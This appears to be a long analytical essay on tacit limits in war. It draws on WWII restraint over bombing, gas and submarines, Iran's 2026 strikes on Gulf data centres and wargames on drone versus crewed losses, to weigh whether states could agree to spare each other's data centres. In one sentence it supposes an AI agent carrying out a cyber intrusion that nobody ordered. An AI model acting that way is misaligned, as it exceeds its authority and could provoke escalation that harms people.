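The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account of why some conduct is more convincing than other conduct in a 1997 article, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. A bluffing government can make the same threat as a sincere one, so a government that wants to be believed has to do something a bluffer would be less willing to do. It can sink costs by paying for something now, such as mobilising troops, or tie its hands by making a public commitment that its own citizens will punish it for breaking. In Fearon's model leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, though he acknowledged that leaders in real crises don't always behave as the model predicts.

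Fearon's reasoning about threats also applies to restraint. Sparing a valuable target resembles sinking a cost, since the attacker gives up a military advantage every day that it holds back. This is the difference between the 30 per cent and 5 per cent columns in the table. An attacker that intends to strike later gives up only the advantage of striking sooner, so the signal is weaker than it looks. A public promise to spare a target would tie the attacker's hands. Hitler's order about London could not signal restraint to the British in either way, because they could not read it.

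Robert Jervis, another political scientist, drew a related distinction between signals and indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Signals get their meaning from an understanding between the parties, and a liar can send them as easily as anyone else. Indices carry some evidence of their own, because the observer thinks they are tied to what the other side can or wants to do. An announcement that power stations are off limits is a signal, while an intercepted order to a bomber squadron is an index, unless the enemy wanted it intercepted.

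Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) explains why governments often don't reason like the analysts in the calculation. People fit new information to what they already believe. They tend to see an enemy's behaviour as more centralised and carefully planned than it is, so they look for an order behind a strike that may have been a lost pilot's mistake. And when an enemy does what they want, they exaggerate their own part in causing it. A government whose power stations are still standing may decide that its threats have worked, when the enemy has only run short of missiles.

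### The stray bombs on London

On the night of 24 August 1940, twelve German bombers overshot their targets, aircraft factories and oil refineries about twenty miles east of London, and bombed the city. Four people died, according to Legro's *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994). Sallagar mentions a rumour of the time that British interference with the Germans' radio navigation had caused the error. If so, the defenders had helped to cause the violation.

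Churchill ordered a reprisal the next day, and the Royal Air Force sent about 100 bombers to Berlin. Three more raids followed before the end of the month. By 30 August, Hitler had authorised an air assault on London, and on 7 September about 300 bombers, with 600 fighters, began the Blitz.

Historians disagree about what the British government believed. Sallagar thinks the government could not have known the bombing was an accident and must have taken it as deliberate. The Luftwaffe had already bombed other ports, the British expected an invasion at any moment, and London was a natural next target. In the calculation, the British started out thinking German restraint was unlikely, so a single raid was enough to convince them there was none.

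Legro suspects that Churchill knew the raid wasn't an attempt to destroy London and wanted an excuse to bomb Berlin. The raid involved only twelve aircraft and did light damage, and on 20 July Churchill had already asked about bombing Berlin, with 1 September as a planning date. Legro also mentions a claim that Britain had intercepted Hitler's order against bombing London, but this is weak evidence because it depends on an uncorroborated interview reported by David Irving, whom an English court later found to have distorted historical evidence. The July request is better evidence, but Churchill had asked for the means to answer an attack on London, which is a reasonable precaution for someone who expected one.

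In their model of limited conflict, Kilgour and Zagare assumed that both sides always know whether someone has crossed the line. In August 1940 everyone knew that bombs had fallen on London, but only the Germans could be sure whether they had intended it, and so whether they had abandoned a limit.

Sallagar thinks that a navigation error may have triggered the Blitz without being its cause. By late August the Luftwaffe had failed to win control of the air, and Hitler faced the humiliation of cancelling an invasion that he had advertised to the world. Bombing London offered him a way to avoid that humiliation. According to an article on Oxford University Press's OUPblog, German commanders had already ordered the final raids on London that were to precede the invasion. Calling the first big raid vengeance satisfied people in western Germany, who had spent weeks in shelters and were demanding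 reprisals. If these accounts are right, the limit on bombing London was close to ending anyway, and the episode shows less about the consequences of an error than it first appears to.

### The raids that Germany ignored

Three months earlier the Germans had faced a similar question and reached the opposite conclusion. On the night of 11 May 1940 RAF bombers attacked Mönchengladbach, in western Germany, possibly by accident. On 15 May the British government approved a bombing offensive against Germany, and the raids continued. Germany had said that its restraint depended on Britain's, but it did not retaliate. According to one of his generals, Hitler supposed that somebody had panicked under the pressure of the battle in France, or that the RAF had acted without permission.

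If both accounts are right, Hitler dismissed an approved British campaign as a lapse, and the British mistook a German accident for policy. Better arithmetic would not have prevented either mistake. The Germans had ample evidence of repeated attacks but discounted it because Hitler still wanted a settlement with Britain.

Sallagar attributes another error by British leaders to their habit of assuming that the enemy thought as they did. They saw reprisal as an exchange in which each side returned roughly what it had received, and they expected Hitler to see it the same way. Hitler instead promised to repay the raids on Berlin a hundredfold. One side may treat a reprisal as a message about where the limit lies while the other treats it as permission to abandon the limit.

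The RAF gave up its own restraint in smaller steps. In May 1940 the cabinet stopped confining its bombers to "purely military objectives", and let them attack any worthwhile target closely related to these. Sallagar says that ministers did not realise how serious this was, and believed they could stop whenever they chose. But crews flying at night could seldom find a particular factory, and they drifted towards bombing whole towns. In 1942 the government formally made the morale of German civilians the main target, approving what its crews already did. A limit is of little use if the attacker's weapons are too inaccurate to comply with it, because neither the victims nor the attacker's own commanders can then tell whether a bomb that hit a forbidden target was meant to.

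### Gas

The European powers had also agreed to limits on gas, and these mostly held. Germany murdered millions of people with gas in its extermination camps, but neither it nor Britain used gas as a weapon in battle. Errors and suspicious incidents were not rare, but in this case both governments worked to keep them from undoing the limits.

During the invasion of Poland in 1939, Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas and killed several Germans. The German army assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered the attack. This was correct, though Legro thinks the assumption came more from hope than from analysis. When the German foreign ministry wanted to use the incident as propaganda, General Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, refused. In the summer of 1941, German commanders in the Soviet Union sent five reports of Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had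 mustard wounds. The high command decided that perhaps one gas bomb had fallen, and took no action.

In December 1943 German bombers hit an American supply ship at Bari, in Italy, that was carrying 2,000 mustard bombs in case Germany started a gas war. Gas drifted over the town. About 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers, many of them from the contaminated water and air. The Allies censored the medical reports, and once they saw that the secret would come out, they prepared a statement that they would not use gas unless the enemy did so first. At Anzio, also in Italy, a German shell hit an Allied store of chemical weapons and the gas drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander sent word that the release was an accident, and his German counterpart believed him. The Anzio story depends on one British official's later account, so it deserves less weight than the others.

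The limit on gas was much clearer than the limit on bombing, as Schelling's theory would require. But clarity alone does not explain why both sides chose to overlook apparent crossings, since a clear line should make a crossing harder to overlook. Schelling's theory explains how enemies find a limit better than it predicts what they do when something breaks it.

### Bargaining or military culture

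George Quester and Jeffrey Legro answer that second question differently. In *Bargaining and Bombing During World War II in Europe* (1963), Quester pointed out that restraint in bombing lasted unexpectedly long after the war began, and explained its course through the two governments' strategies. He developed this account in *Deterrence Before Hiroshima* (1966), suggesting that Churchill had a good reason to end the restraint in August 1940. The Luftwaffe was wearing down the RAF's fighter force, and Britain would lose the war if it lost its fighters. A raid on Berlin might provoke Hitler into attacking London instead of the fighter force, which would give the fighters a rest.

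On this view Churchill broke the limit because he had come to prefer a war without it. The explanation fits the Luftwaffe's switch to London, but Legro found little direct evidence that Churchill intended the switch, and Sallagar observed that on 24 August the fighter force was in much better condition than it would be two weeks later. Quester may be inferring a plan from the outcome alone. Even so, this is a serious possibility for any limit on targets, because a government may welcome an enemy's attack on its cities or data centres if it draws bombers away from something the government needs more.

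Legro, who later set out his theory at length in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), argued that each armed service has a culture, a shared set of beliefs about the right way to fight, which influences what its government does after an accident. If the forbidden method suits that culture, officers call the incident deliberate and press for a response in kind; otherwise, they doubt the reports and keep the incident quiet.

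The RAF had believed since the 1920s that bombing could win wars by itself. Its first leader, Hugh Trenchard, thought that the effect of bombs on morale outweighed the physical damage by twenty to one. The Luftwaffe mostly planned to support armies on the ground. So Britain retaliated for an accidental bombing, while Germany did not retaliate for a bombing campaign. Neither army liked gas. British officers resented the civilian chemists who came with it, and it slowed the fast attacks the Germans relied on.

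Legro's submarine cases concern the error rate, which the calculation treated as fixed. In September 1939 Hitler wanted to avoid provoking Britain and ordered his submarines to obey the treaty rules protecting passenger ships. On the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the British liner *Athenia* without warning, killing 112 people. The submarine's captain said he had mistaken the ship for an armed cruiser, although the evening was clear and he was close to it. German crews had trained to attack merchant shipping, and received instructions on the rules only on the eve of war. British crews had trained to attack warships, and in their first accident they sank another British submarine. That December a British submarine met the German liner *Bremen* and ordered it to stop, as the rules required, instead of torpedoing it.

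Germany sank the *Athenia* in error when the war was only hours old, so it had no record of following the rules that could have suggested the sinking was a mistake. Britain said the sinking was deliberate and introduced defensive measures, some of which broke the spirit of the rules. German submariners used these measures to argue for an end to their restrictions, and by October Germany was attacking British merchant ships largely without restraint.

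Legro compared his theory with three others across seven cases, and only his matched the outcome every time. The theory that all armies push for escalation, for example, was right in three. But seven cases are few, and he himself decided what each theory predicted. Ordinary strategy also explains some of the same restraint. Legro concedes that Hitler's hope of peace with Britain partly explains why Germany held back. Sallagar's view that Hitler was keeping the bombing of London in reserve explains much of the rest.

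British decisions about gas give an observer stronger evidence. In 1942 the British army preferred to ignore reports that Japan was using gas in China, because retaliation might bring gas attacks on India. Fear explains that choice just as well as culture does. But by 1944 India was no longer in danger, and the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence of Japanese gas use. That year they also opposed using gas against Germany, partly because it would have displaced the explosive and incendiary bombs that the RAF preferred.

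Anyone proposing that two states spare each other's data centres has to know what the states' armed forces want to do, as well as whether the limit is clear. An air force that has long planned to attack an enemy's electricity and communications may treat one stray hit as proof that the limit no longer holds. Cyber forces could likewise press their government to abandon the limit after an AI agent carries out an intrusion that nobody ordered.

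## The attacks on Gulf data centres in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against Israel and against the Gulf states that host American bases. Within a day its drones had damaged three data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm. Over the next nine months Iran announced more attacks on American data centres in the Gulf, some of which nobody else confirmed, and threatened others. It usually said it was responding to something its enemies had done.

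### The first strikes

On 1 March, according to the technology news site 404 Media, Amazon wrote on its status page that "objects" had struck a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, causing sparks and a fire, and that firefighters had cut the power. Amazon did not mention an attack in this first public account. A day later it said that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the UAE and that a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it, according to a statement reproduced in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026).

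Fortune (2026) reported failures in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region, but AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* described the disruption as local and limited. Amazon splits each of its cloud regions into at least three "availability zones", clusters of data centres some distance apart, so that others can take over when one fails. The strikes were the first time military action had disrupted a major American technology company's data centre, according to *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (Reuters, in Tuoi Tre News).

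Stray drones are an unlikely explanation for direct hits on two separate Amazon sites in the UAE. Bahrain is less clear. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from a British defence think tank, attributes the damage there to debris from a nearby strike. (It also puts the UAE strikes before sunrise, but the 4:30 a.m. on Amazon's status page was Pacific time, which is 4:30 in the afternoon in Dubai.)

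Yet Iran's Fars news agency said Iran had attacked the Bahrain site on purpose. It said the aim was to identify what such centres did for the enemy's military and intelligence work. Fortune noted that the American military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence functions. Amazon declined to comment on the Iranian claim, and it was not known whether the strikes had interrupted any military work.

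An official in Washington or Abu Dhabi could have inferred several different policies from Iran's attacks that week. Iran might have been trying to hit whatever helped American forces, to hurt American companies, or to damage the Gulf economies in general, since its missiles and drones were also landing on airports, hotels and energy plants. The explanation from Fars, which came after the strike, fits only the first.

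### A bank in Tehran

On the night of 10 March a missile hit a building belonging to Bank Sepah, Iran's oldest bank. Accounts differ on what the building was. Oman Observer's *Iran signals it will hit US, Israeli economic and tech targets* reported that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called it a branch "full of employees". Reuters' *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026) followed an Iranian news agency in calling it an administrative building, and added that the bank had historical links to the military. American Banker's *Iran names US banks as targets, ratcheting up cyber threat* cited a report by Iran International, a Saudi-affiliated outlet, that it was the bank's digital security centre and that the bank was processing soldiers' salaries at the time. w.media's *Bank data center targetted in Iran* (2026) called it a data centre.

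The strike would set a different precedent under each description. If the building was a data centre, Iran's enemies had done to Iran roughly what Iran had done to Amazon ten days earlier. If it was the army's paymaster, they had attacked military finance and might still consider ordinary banks off limits. Khatam al-Anbiya, the Iranian military's central operational command, treated it as a bank. On 11 March a spokesman announced that Iran would target American and Israeli banks and "economic centres" in the region. The command told people to stay a kilometre away from banks.

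Translators differed on one phrase of this statement. In the Oman Observer's version, from the French agency AFP, the enemy had given Iran "free rein" to attack these targets. In The New Republic's *Iran to Target Tech Companies Like Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*, the enemy had left Iran's "hands open". In the Reuters version, the enemy was "forcing our hand". The first two phrases mean that Iran is free to attack, and the third that it is forced to. An enemy that reads the third may expect the attacks to end if it stops bombing banks, but the first two suggest no obvious end. Britain and Germany had a similar misunderstanding about reprisals in 1940.

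That day Tasnim, a news agency affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, published a list of offices and infrastructure in the Gulf and Israel belonging to Google, Microsoft, Palantir, IBM, Nvidia, Oracle and others. It called them "Iran's new targets". Tasnim argued that the war had become an "infrastructure war", so the range of legitimate targets had grown. Within a day, the bombing of one bank had become a reason to attack other banks, then "economic centres", then the offices of technology companies.

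On 13 March a drone hit the Dubai International Financial Centre and slightly damaged one building. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the district houses banks such as Goldman Sachs and a Ritz-Carlton hotel. Iran had named a category of target and then hit something in it, and an enemy trying to learn Iran's categories would look for that pattern. But Iran had already been attacking the UAE for two weeks, and a drone might have reached the district even if Iran had not named the category.

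### The warning to technology companies

Drones disrupted Amazon's cloud service in Bahrain again later in March. Amazon reported the disruption on 23 March (Bensinger, 2026, *Exclusive-Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*), but did not give the exact location or the extent of any damage (AFP, 2026, *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*).

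On 31 March the Revolutionary Guards threatened to attack 18 technology companies in the region (some reports said 17), and told their staff to leave and anyone living within a kilometre to evacuate. MEA Tech Watch's *Iran strikes Batelco headquarters in Bahrain* lists Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon, Intel, IBM, Tesla, Oracle and Nvidia among the companies, as well as G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi. The threat therefore covered at least one Emirati firm, although the press described it as aimed at American technology firms.

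The Guards acted on it within about a day. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed that crews were putting out a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack, but did not name the company. *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) reported that a person familiar with the matter had told the Financial Times that the strike damaged Amazon's cloud operations. Business Today's *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (2026) identified the building as the headquarters of Batelco, Bahrain's main telecoms company, which manages AWS systems there. The name on the building would therefore have identified the target as a telecoms company, not as part of Amazon's cloud operations.

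On 2 April the Guards claimed to have struck two data centres, Amazon's in Bahrain and Oracle's in Dubai. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026) quoted their reason as "the killing of Iranians". American and Israeli strikes had been killing Iranian leaders since the first day of the war, so this does not explain why the Guards did not threaten the companies until the end of March. Amazon later acknowledged that it had lost a second availability zone in Bahrain in April, which supports the claim about Bahrain. Dubai's authorities denied the strike there, according to Asianet Newsable's *Iran Claims Strike On Oracle Data Centre in Dubai* (2026). Microsoft was on both of Iran's lists, but owners have confirmed damage only to Amazon's operations.

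In April Iran also threatened the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, which TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad* (2026) describes as a $30 billion AI data centre backed by OpenAI and Nvidia. Iran presented this as a response to American threats against Iranian power plants. Of all Iran's statements about data centres up to then, this one came closest to bargaining as Schelling described it. It concerned one site that everybody could identify, and it was tied to an action the United States could still decide not to take.

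### Ceasefires and the July missiles

The two sides agreed a ceasefire in April and a 14-point memorandum in June. The June agreement soon broke down over the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage that used to carry about a fifth of the world's oil. *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over* (Holland and Alashray, 2026) reported on 11 July that President Trump considered the ceasefire finished, although talks would go on. At the time, Washington was demanding that Iran stop attacking ships.

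Later that month the Guards claimed that their cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's "central data infrastructure" in Bahrain. In the same statement, according to the trade magazine Capacity, they claimed to have attacked American air defences and radars in two other parts of the country. They described all this as retaliation for an attack on Darkhovin, in south-western Iran, where Iran is building a nuclear power plant that the Guards called civilian. Two days later, according to an AFP report carried by NDTV, they announced that they had destroyed Amazon's "intelligence data centre" in Bahrain, this time stressing its work for the American army.

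Neither Amazon nor Bahrain had commented when AFP reported the second claim. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* reported that the latest entry on Amazon's status page was from 30 April and concerned the UAE.

Amazon's Bahrain region had already been out of service since April. Reuters' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reported the company's September account that the region became unavailable after the second zone was damaged, by which time most customers had moved their work elsewhere. If the July missiles hit anything, they hit a site that was no longer serving customers. The Guards may not have known this, or they may have wanted a reprisal that would do little further harm but that they could announce at home as the destruction of an American asset. The second motive would be a kind of restraint, but only someone who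 knew the state of Amazon's equipment could have noticed it.

In September Amazon gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. The lost UAE zone has the same identifier, quoted in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), as the zone that "objects" struck on 1 March. Amazon was still working to recover the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. The UAE was revising its plans for a major AI campus.

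### The threat of 30 November

Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told CNN in an interview broadcast on 30 November that "this time we will also target artificial intelligence data centers" (Landymore, *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers*, 2026). He meant sites that American companies are building in the Middle East, and he predicted a crisis in the United States worse than the one in 1929. IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* (2026) reported that experts doubted this and thought the Gulf states would bear more of the damage. Rezaei named no site and did not say that anyone had ordered an attack.

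He made the threat conditional on the United States resuming military action, but reports show that the fighting had already resumed. Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East* says that the April ceasefire halted the fighting, but it did so only for a time. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) counted two major diplomatic efforts by August, each of which had produced only a pause. A week before the interview, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that the two countries were still exchanging strikes, though with less intensity than in the spring. According to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*, Washington called its own strikes limited or defensive.

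Rezaei was therefore threatening to respond if fighting resumed, although it had never entirely stopped. He evidently meant a return to fighting on the scale of March, and Iran had put up with smaller strikes without claiming any new attack on a data centre. But he did not say how large an American strike would have to be to trigger a response, and the autumn's exchanges do not show it either. An American planner could tell from the interview what kind of target Iran would hit, but not which raid would provoke the attack.

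There has been no confirmed attack on an AI data centre in the Gulf since then, and the confrontation has mostly concerned shipping. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported on 4 December that the Guards claimed three tankers had struck mines in the strait within a day. The American navy had turned back at least 163 vessels to enforce a blockade of Iranian ports. Trump said that new Israeli strikes on Iran would "make sense" once Israel had a government. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reported that Qatar was still trying to revive the talks.

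### What the other side answered

The Gulf states condemned the Iranian attacks as violations of their sovereignty and said they had not taken part in the war. They said much less about particular data centres. Bahrain confirmed a fire without naming the company, and Dubai denied that anyone had hit Oracle.

They said little because they want foreign companies to keep building there. But saying little makes tacit bargaining harder. Either Iran hit the Oracle site and its enemies denied that it had crossed any line, or Iran did not hit it and claimed a crossing that never happened. In both cases, the two sides lacked the shared knowledge of crossings that Kilgour and Zagare's model assumes.

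The United States and Israel did not publicly treat data centres as a separate issue. Washington demanded an end to attacks on ships and later relied on its blockade. Trump said in November that he was "highly unlikely" to need to order a return to war. Not returning to war would have met Rezaei's condition, but Trump was talking about Iran's nuclear programme, and Rezaei had not yet made the threat. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, openly favoured going back to war.

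If one side names categories of targets and the other never refers to them, the first side can't tell whether the other has understood. Private messages may have passed through the mediators, Qatar or Pakistan, but none has become public.

### Which categories could the enemy see?

The table sets Iran's stated reasons beside its targets.

| Date (2026) | Reason Iran gave | What it claimed to have hit or threatened to hit | What others confirmed |
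|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Support for American forces | Amazon in Bahrain | Damage there and at two Amazon sites in the UAE |
| 11 March | Strike on Bank Sepah | Banks and "economic centres"; Tasnim added technology firms | Minor damage in Dubai's financial district |
| 31 March to 2 April | Killing of Iranians | 18 technology companies; Amazon in Bahrain and Oracle in Dubai | Fire at a Bahraini company; later, loss of a second Amazon zone. Dubai denied the Oracle strike |
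| April | American threats to power plants | Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi | No strike |
| July | Attack at Darkhovin | Amazon in Bahrain, with American radars and air defences | Nothing about the Amazon site |
| 30 November | Any American return to war | AI data centres under construction | No strike by early December |

Most of these categories mark differences of kind, as Schelling's theory requires. "Banks" and "data centres" do, but "economic centres" barely does, because an enemy could not list what falls outside it. Reports disagreed on the length of the list of 18 companies, which should have been the clearest category because a list needs no interpretation. A list of owners is also hard to apply to physical targets when Amazon's machines are in Batelco's building.

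Iran named what it would attack but hardly ever what it would spare. Rezaei's word "also" implies that Iran had previously spared AI data centres, and Landymore noted that the sites already hit were not AI sites. The attacks alone would probably have given an observer little evidence of this. TechSpot puts the number of data centres in the six Gulf states at around 115. Suppose that five of them were AI sites and that Iran damaged four of the 115 at random, which is roughly how many damaged sites Amazon's statements account for. Iran would miss all five AI sites about 84 per cent of the time. An observer who initially thought it 50 per cent likely that Iran was sparing AI sites should therefore have raised that estimate to only about 54 per cent after seeing none hit. The evidence was probably weaker still, because an AI campus under construction does little for an enemy's armed forces and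 so was a less attractive target in March.

The concentration on Amazon, by contrast, was easy to see. If Amazon ran ten of the 115 sites, four random hits would all fall on Amazon about three times in 100,000. These figures are also invented, and hits on nearby sites in one campaign are not independent. Amazon also reports its outages publicly, while other owners may have kept quiet about damage. Even so, the pattern is hard to explain by chance. But an observer can't tell from it whether Iran chose Amazon because it is American, because it supplies the American military or because it owns the largest sites within easy reach.

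Amazon also has a cloud region in Israel. In March the company told customers to move their work out of the UAE and Bahrain but not Israel, although Iran was firing at Israel too. The difference may reflect Iranian restraint, but Israel's air defences or Iran's choice of other targets could explain it just as well.

### Bargaining or justification?

There is some evidence that Iran used these categories to bargain. It announced them before attacking, and its announcements were fairly accurate. A drone reached Dubai's financial district two days after Iran named the banks, and the strike on Batelco's headquarters came about a day after the warning to technology companies. A government that only wanted an excuse could have attacked first and explained afterwards. By warning people to stay away, Iran also gave up some surprise and let companies move staff and data, which makes the warnings a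 mildly costly signal in Fearon's sense. Iran probably didn't give up much, since a warning that empties offices and frightens investors already achieves much of what an attacker wants.

The first strikes fit the other reading better. Iran hit Amazon's data centres on 1 March, ten days before the attack on Bank Sepah and a month before the warning to technology companies, so neither event can explain why Iran began attacking them.

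Iran's reasons also kept changing while the target stayed the same. It justified attacks on Amazon in Bahrain by the site's military role in March, by the killing of Iranians in April and by the attack on Darkhovin in July, then returned to the military role two days later. To address these reasons, the Americans could have moved their military computing elsewhere, stopped killing Iranian leaders or left Darkhovin alone, but they had no grounds for thinking that any one of these would protect the site. The military reason is a particular problem for the bargaining view because Iran, according to NDTV, considers any facility the American military uses for strikes on Iran a legitimate target for retaliation. On that principle, Amazon would remain a target whatever the United States spared.

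Iran's replies also seldom matched what they were replying to. The only reply in kind was the threat to a bank in return for a bank, and Tasnim's list extended that threat to technology companies the same day. Iran had few ways of replying in kind, so the mismatch is less significant than it seems. It could not easily reach power plants or political leaders in the United States, whereas American data centres in the Gulf were close by. Still, a government that has to answer every kind of injury with the same kind of target can't use that target to show its enemy which injury it objects to most.

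Attacks on data centres rose and fell with the general intensity of the war. If data centres had been a separate item in the bargaining, the attacks should have tracked what the United States and Israel were bombing. Confirmed damage came in March and April, a lull followed the April ceasefire, and Iran's claims resumed in July, when Capacity described the fighting as intensifying again. No attacks became public during the smaller exchanges of the autumn. Rezaei's threat fits this pattern, so he may simply have been describing how Iran already behaved, attacking data centres in a full-scale war and mostly leaving them alone otherwise. That would be a real limit, but three episodes are thin evidence for it, and no level of fighting stands out as the threshold.

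A new Israeli attack would test Rezaei's condition, which concerned only American action. The Associated Press reported in early December that Netanyahu had been close to ordering strikes, which his office denied. After the strike on Bank Sepah, which The New Republic attributed to Israel alone, the Iranian command blamed both the United States and Israel and threatened both countries' banks. If Iran still makes no distinction between them, an Israeli attack could lead it to strike American data centres even if the United States met Rezaei's condition.

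## Striking equipment while sparing people

In 2026, Iran named the buildings it threatened to destroy, and in some of the threats it told the people inside to leave. This suggests a limit that two states might keep in a conflict over AI, under which they could destroy each other's machines but not kill each other's people.

### Why a death stands out

Schelling's argument for "none" applies to deaths as well as to nuclear weapons, since zero is the only number of dead engineers that stands out. Deaths are also easy to observe. A dead person has a name, an employer and relatives, so the news usually gets out within hours, and neither government can easily deny or invent a death. Damage to machines is harder to establish, as the dispute over Oracle's data centre in Dubai showed.

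Governments also point to deaths when they justify a new stage of a conflict. Iran widened its list of targets in March after a strike on a bank. Wilkins writes in *Iran Declares Google and Microsoft to Be Military Targets* that the strike reportedly killed several civilian employees.

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg compares two incidents from 2015. In October Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

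But a deadly attack doesn't always bring a reprisal. North Korea killed 31 Americans when it shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969. The United States sent a large force to the region, but President Nixon ordered no strike.

### Drones and pilots

Real incidents differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a crew, so Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist who had served in the US Air Force, ran wargames that differed only in whether the aircraft had one. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, each acting as an American planning staff. The teams had 30 minutes to propose a response to a fictional state that had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died.

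None of the four drone teams proposed military strikes, while all three other teams did. If the presence of a crew had made no difference, a split this complete would have occurred by chance about once in 35 times.

The teams that had lost a drone proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts and shows of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said. But several players worried that doing nothing would invite attacks on crewed aircraft. The teams that had lost a crew still tried to limit the killing. One chose to bomb aircraft hangars because few people were likely to die there, and another picked a single missile site. So even the players who thought a death justified force distinguished between equipment and people when choosing targets.

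Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers, who chose among five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. He varied whether the pilot of the crewed aircraft died, was captured or was rescued. The officers favoured harsher responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to that of a drone, even when the pilot survived.

There were only a few games, all the players were American, and no opposing team responded to their moves. Lin-Greenberg also expects restraint to weaken if a state keeps losing drones.

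In June 2019, an event closely resembled his scenario when Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million. The next day, President Trump said he had stopped a strike on three Iranian targets with ten minutes to go, because a general had told him that 150 people could die (DW, *Trump called off Iran strikes over potential death toll*, 2019). He called this "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". He had already told reporters that a crew on board would have made "a big, big difference". The United States responded with a cyberattack. Lin-Greenberg had published his first results in War on the Rocks five months earlier, so he did not fit his theory to this case.

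The evidence for Trump's motive is mostly his own account, and parts of it are odd. In *Trump Stopped Strike on Iran Because It Was 'Not Proportionate'*, Shear, Cooper and Schmitt (2019) thought it unclear why he would have received a casualty estimate so late. Fortune (2019) noted that he had long opposed being drawn into a war in the Middle East, which might have been reason enough to call off the strike. But even if the estimate of 150 deaths was an excuse, by citing it publicly he told Iran what he thought separated a small incident from a large one.

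Six months later, in December 2019, a rocket killed an American contractor in Iraq. The United States blamed a militia backed by Iran and bombed it. After a crowd attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, the United States killed Qassem Soleimani, Iran's best-known general. Iran warned the Iraqi government, then fired ballistic missiles at bases housing American troops. Trump announced that no Americans had been harmed and ordered no further strikes. He would have known before he spoke if the missiles had killed anyone, but the Pentagon disclosed only over the following weeks, after the crisis had passed, that more than 100 soldiers had suffered brain injuries.

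More recent work mostly supports the distinction. *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025) describes Lin-Greenberg's book *The Remote Revolution*, which concludes that drones have not usually made clashes worse but warns that they have made them more common. NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their airspace, but when three crewed Russian jets entered Estonia's in September 2025, NATO intercepted the jets without firing.

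People may attack machines more readily because they expect a mild response. In a survey described by CNAS, an American think tank, 72 per cent of respondents would support shooting down an enemy drone over disputed territory, but only 45 per cent would support shooting down a piloted aircraft. If two governments both came to expect no serious reprisal for attacking data centres, they would probably attack more of them.

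Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* summarises another experiment, in which Americans preferred their own side to choose strikes that would kill fewer civilians, even when these were less likely to succeed. They also cared about the type of weapon, even when the expected deaths were equal.

### From drones to data centres

None of these studies asked about data centres, and the comparison is weakest on cost. Lin-Greenberg found some anger among teams that lost a crew, but the players mostly discussed what the loss had cost and how to prevent the next one. One called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset". A Predator cost about $4 million and the crewed plane about $17 million, so the teams that lost a crew also lost the more expensive machine. The 2019 case suggests that price matters less than the crew, but the $30 billion Stargate campus that Iran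 threatened costs about 230 times as much as the Navy drone in that case. A government that believes its security depends on leading in AI might care more about losing its main frontier data centre than about losing four airmen.

An attack that destroys equipment but kills no one may provoke nearly as large a response as a deadly one, though it could still affect the kind of response. A government that has lost only machines has a reason to hit machines in return, because if it killed people it would be blamed for the first deaths.

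A finished data centre needs few staff on site, so an attack on one has a fair chance of killing nobody. A large campus under construction can have thousands of builders. Iran's security chief threatened such campuses in November, according to i24NEWS's *Iran threatens to target US companies’ data centers if war resumes* (2026). Cook (2026), in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, quotes him measuring the damage in American families' "investments and wealth". He did not mention the builders, so an observer can't tell whether he meant to spare them.

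An enemy would also find this limit hard to see in a war that was already killing many people, where sparing a few technicians would hardly stand out. More than 2,000 people had died in Iran by the end of March, according to official figures reported in Infobae's *Irán amenaza con atacar instalaciones de casi 20 grandes compañías de EEUU* (2026). Lin-Greenberg makes his strongest claims about crises short of war.

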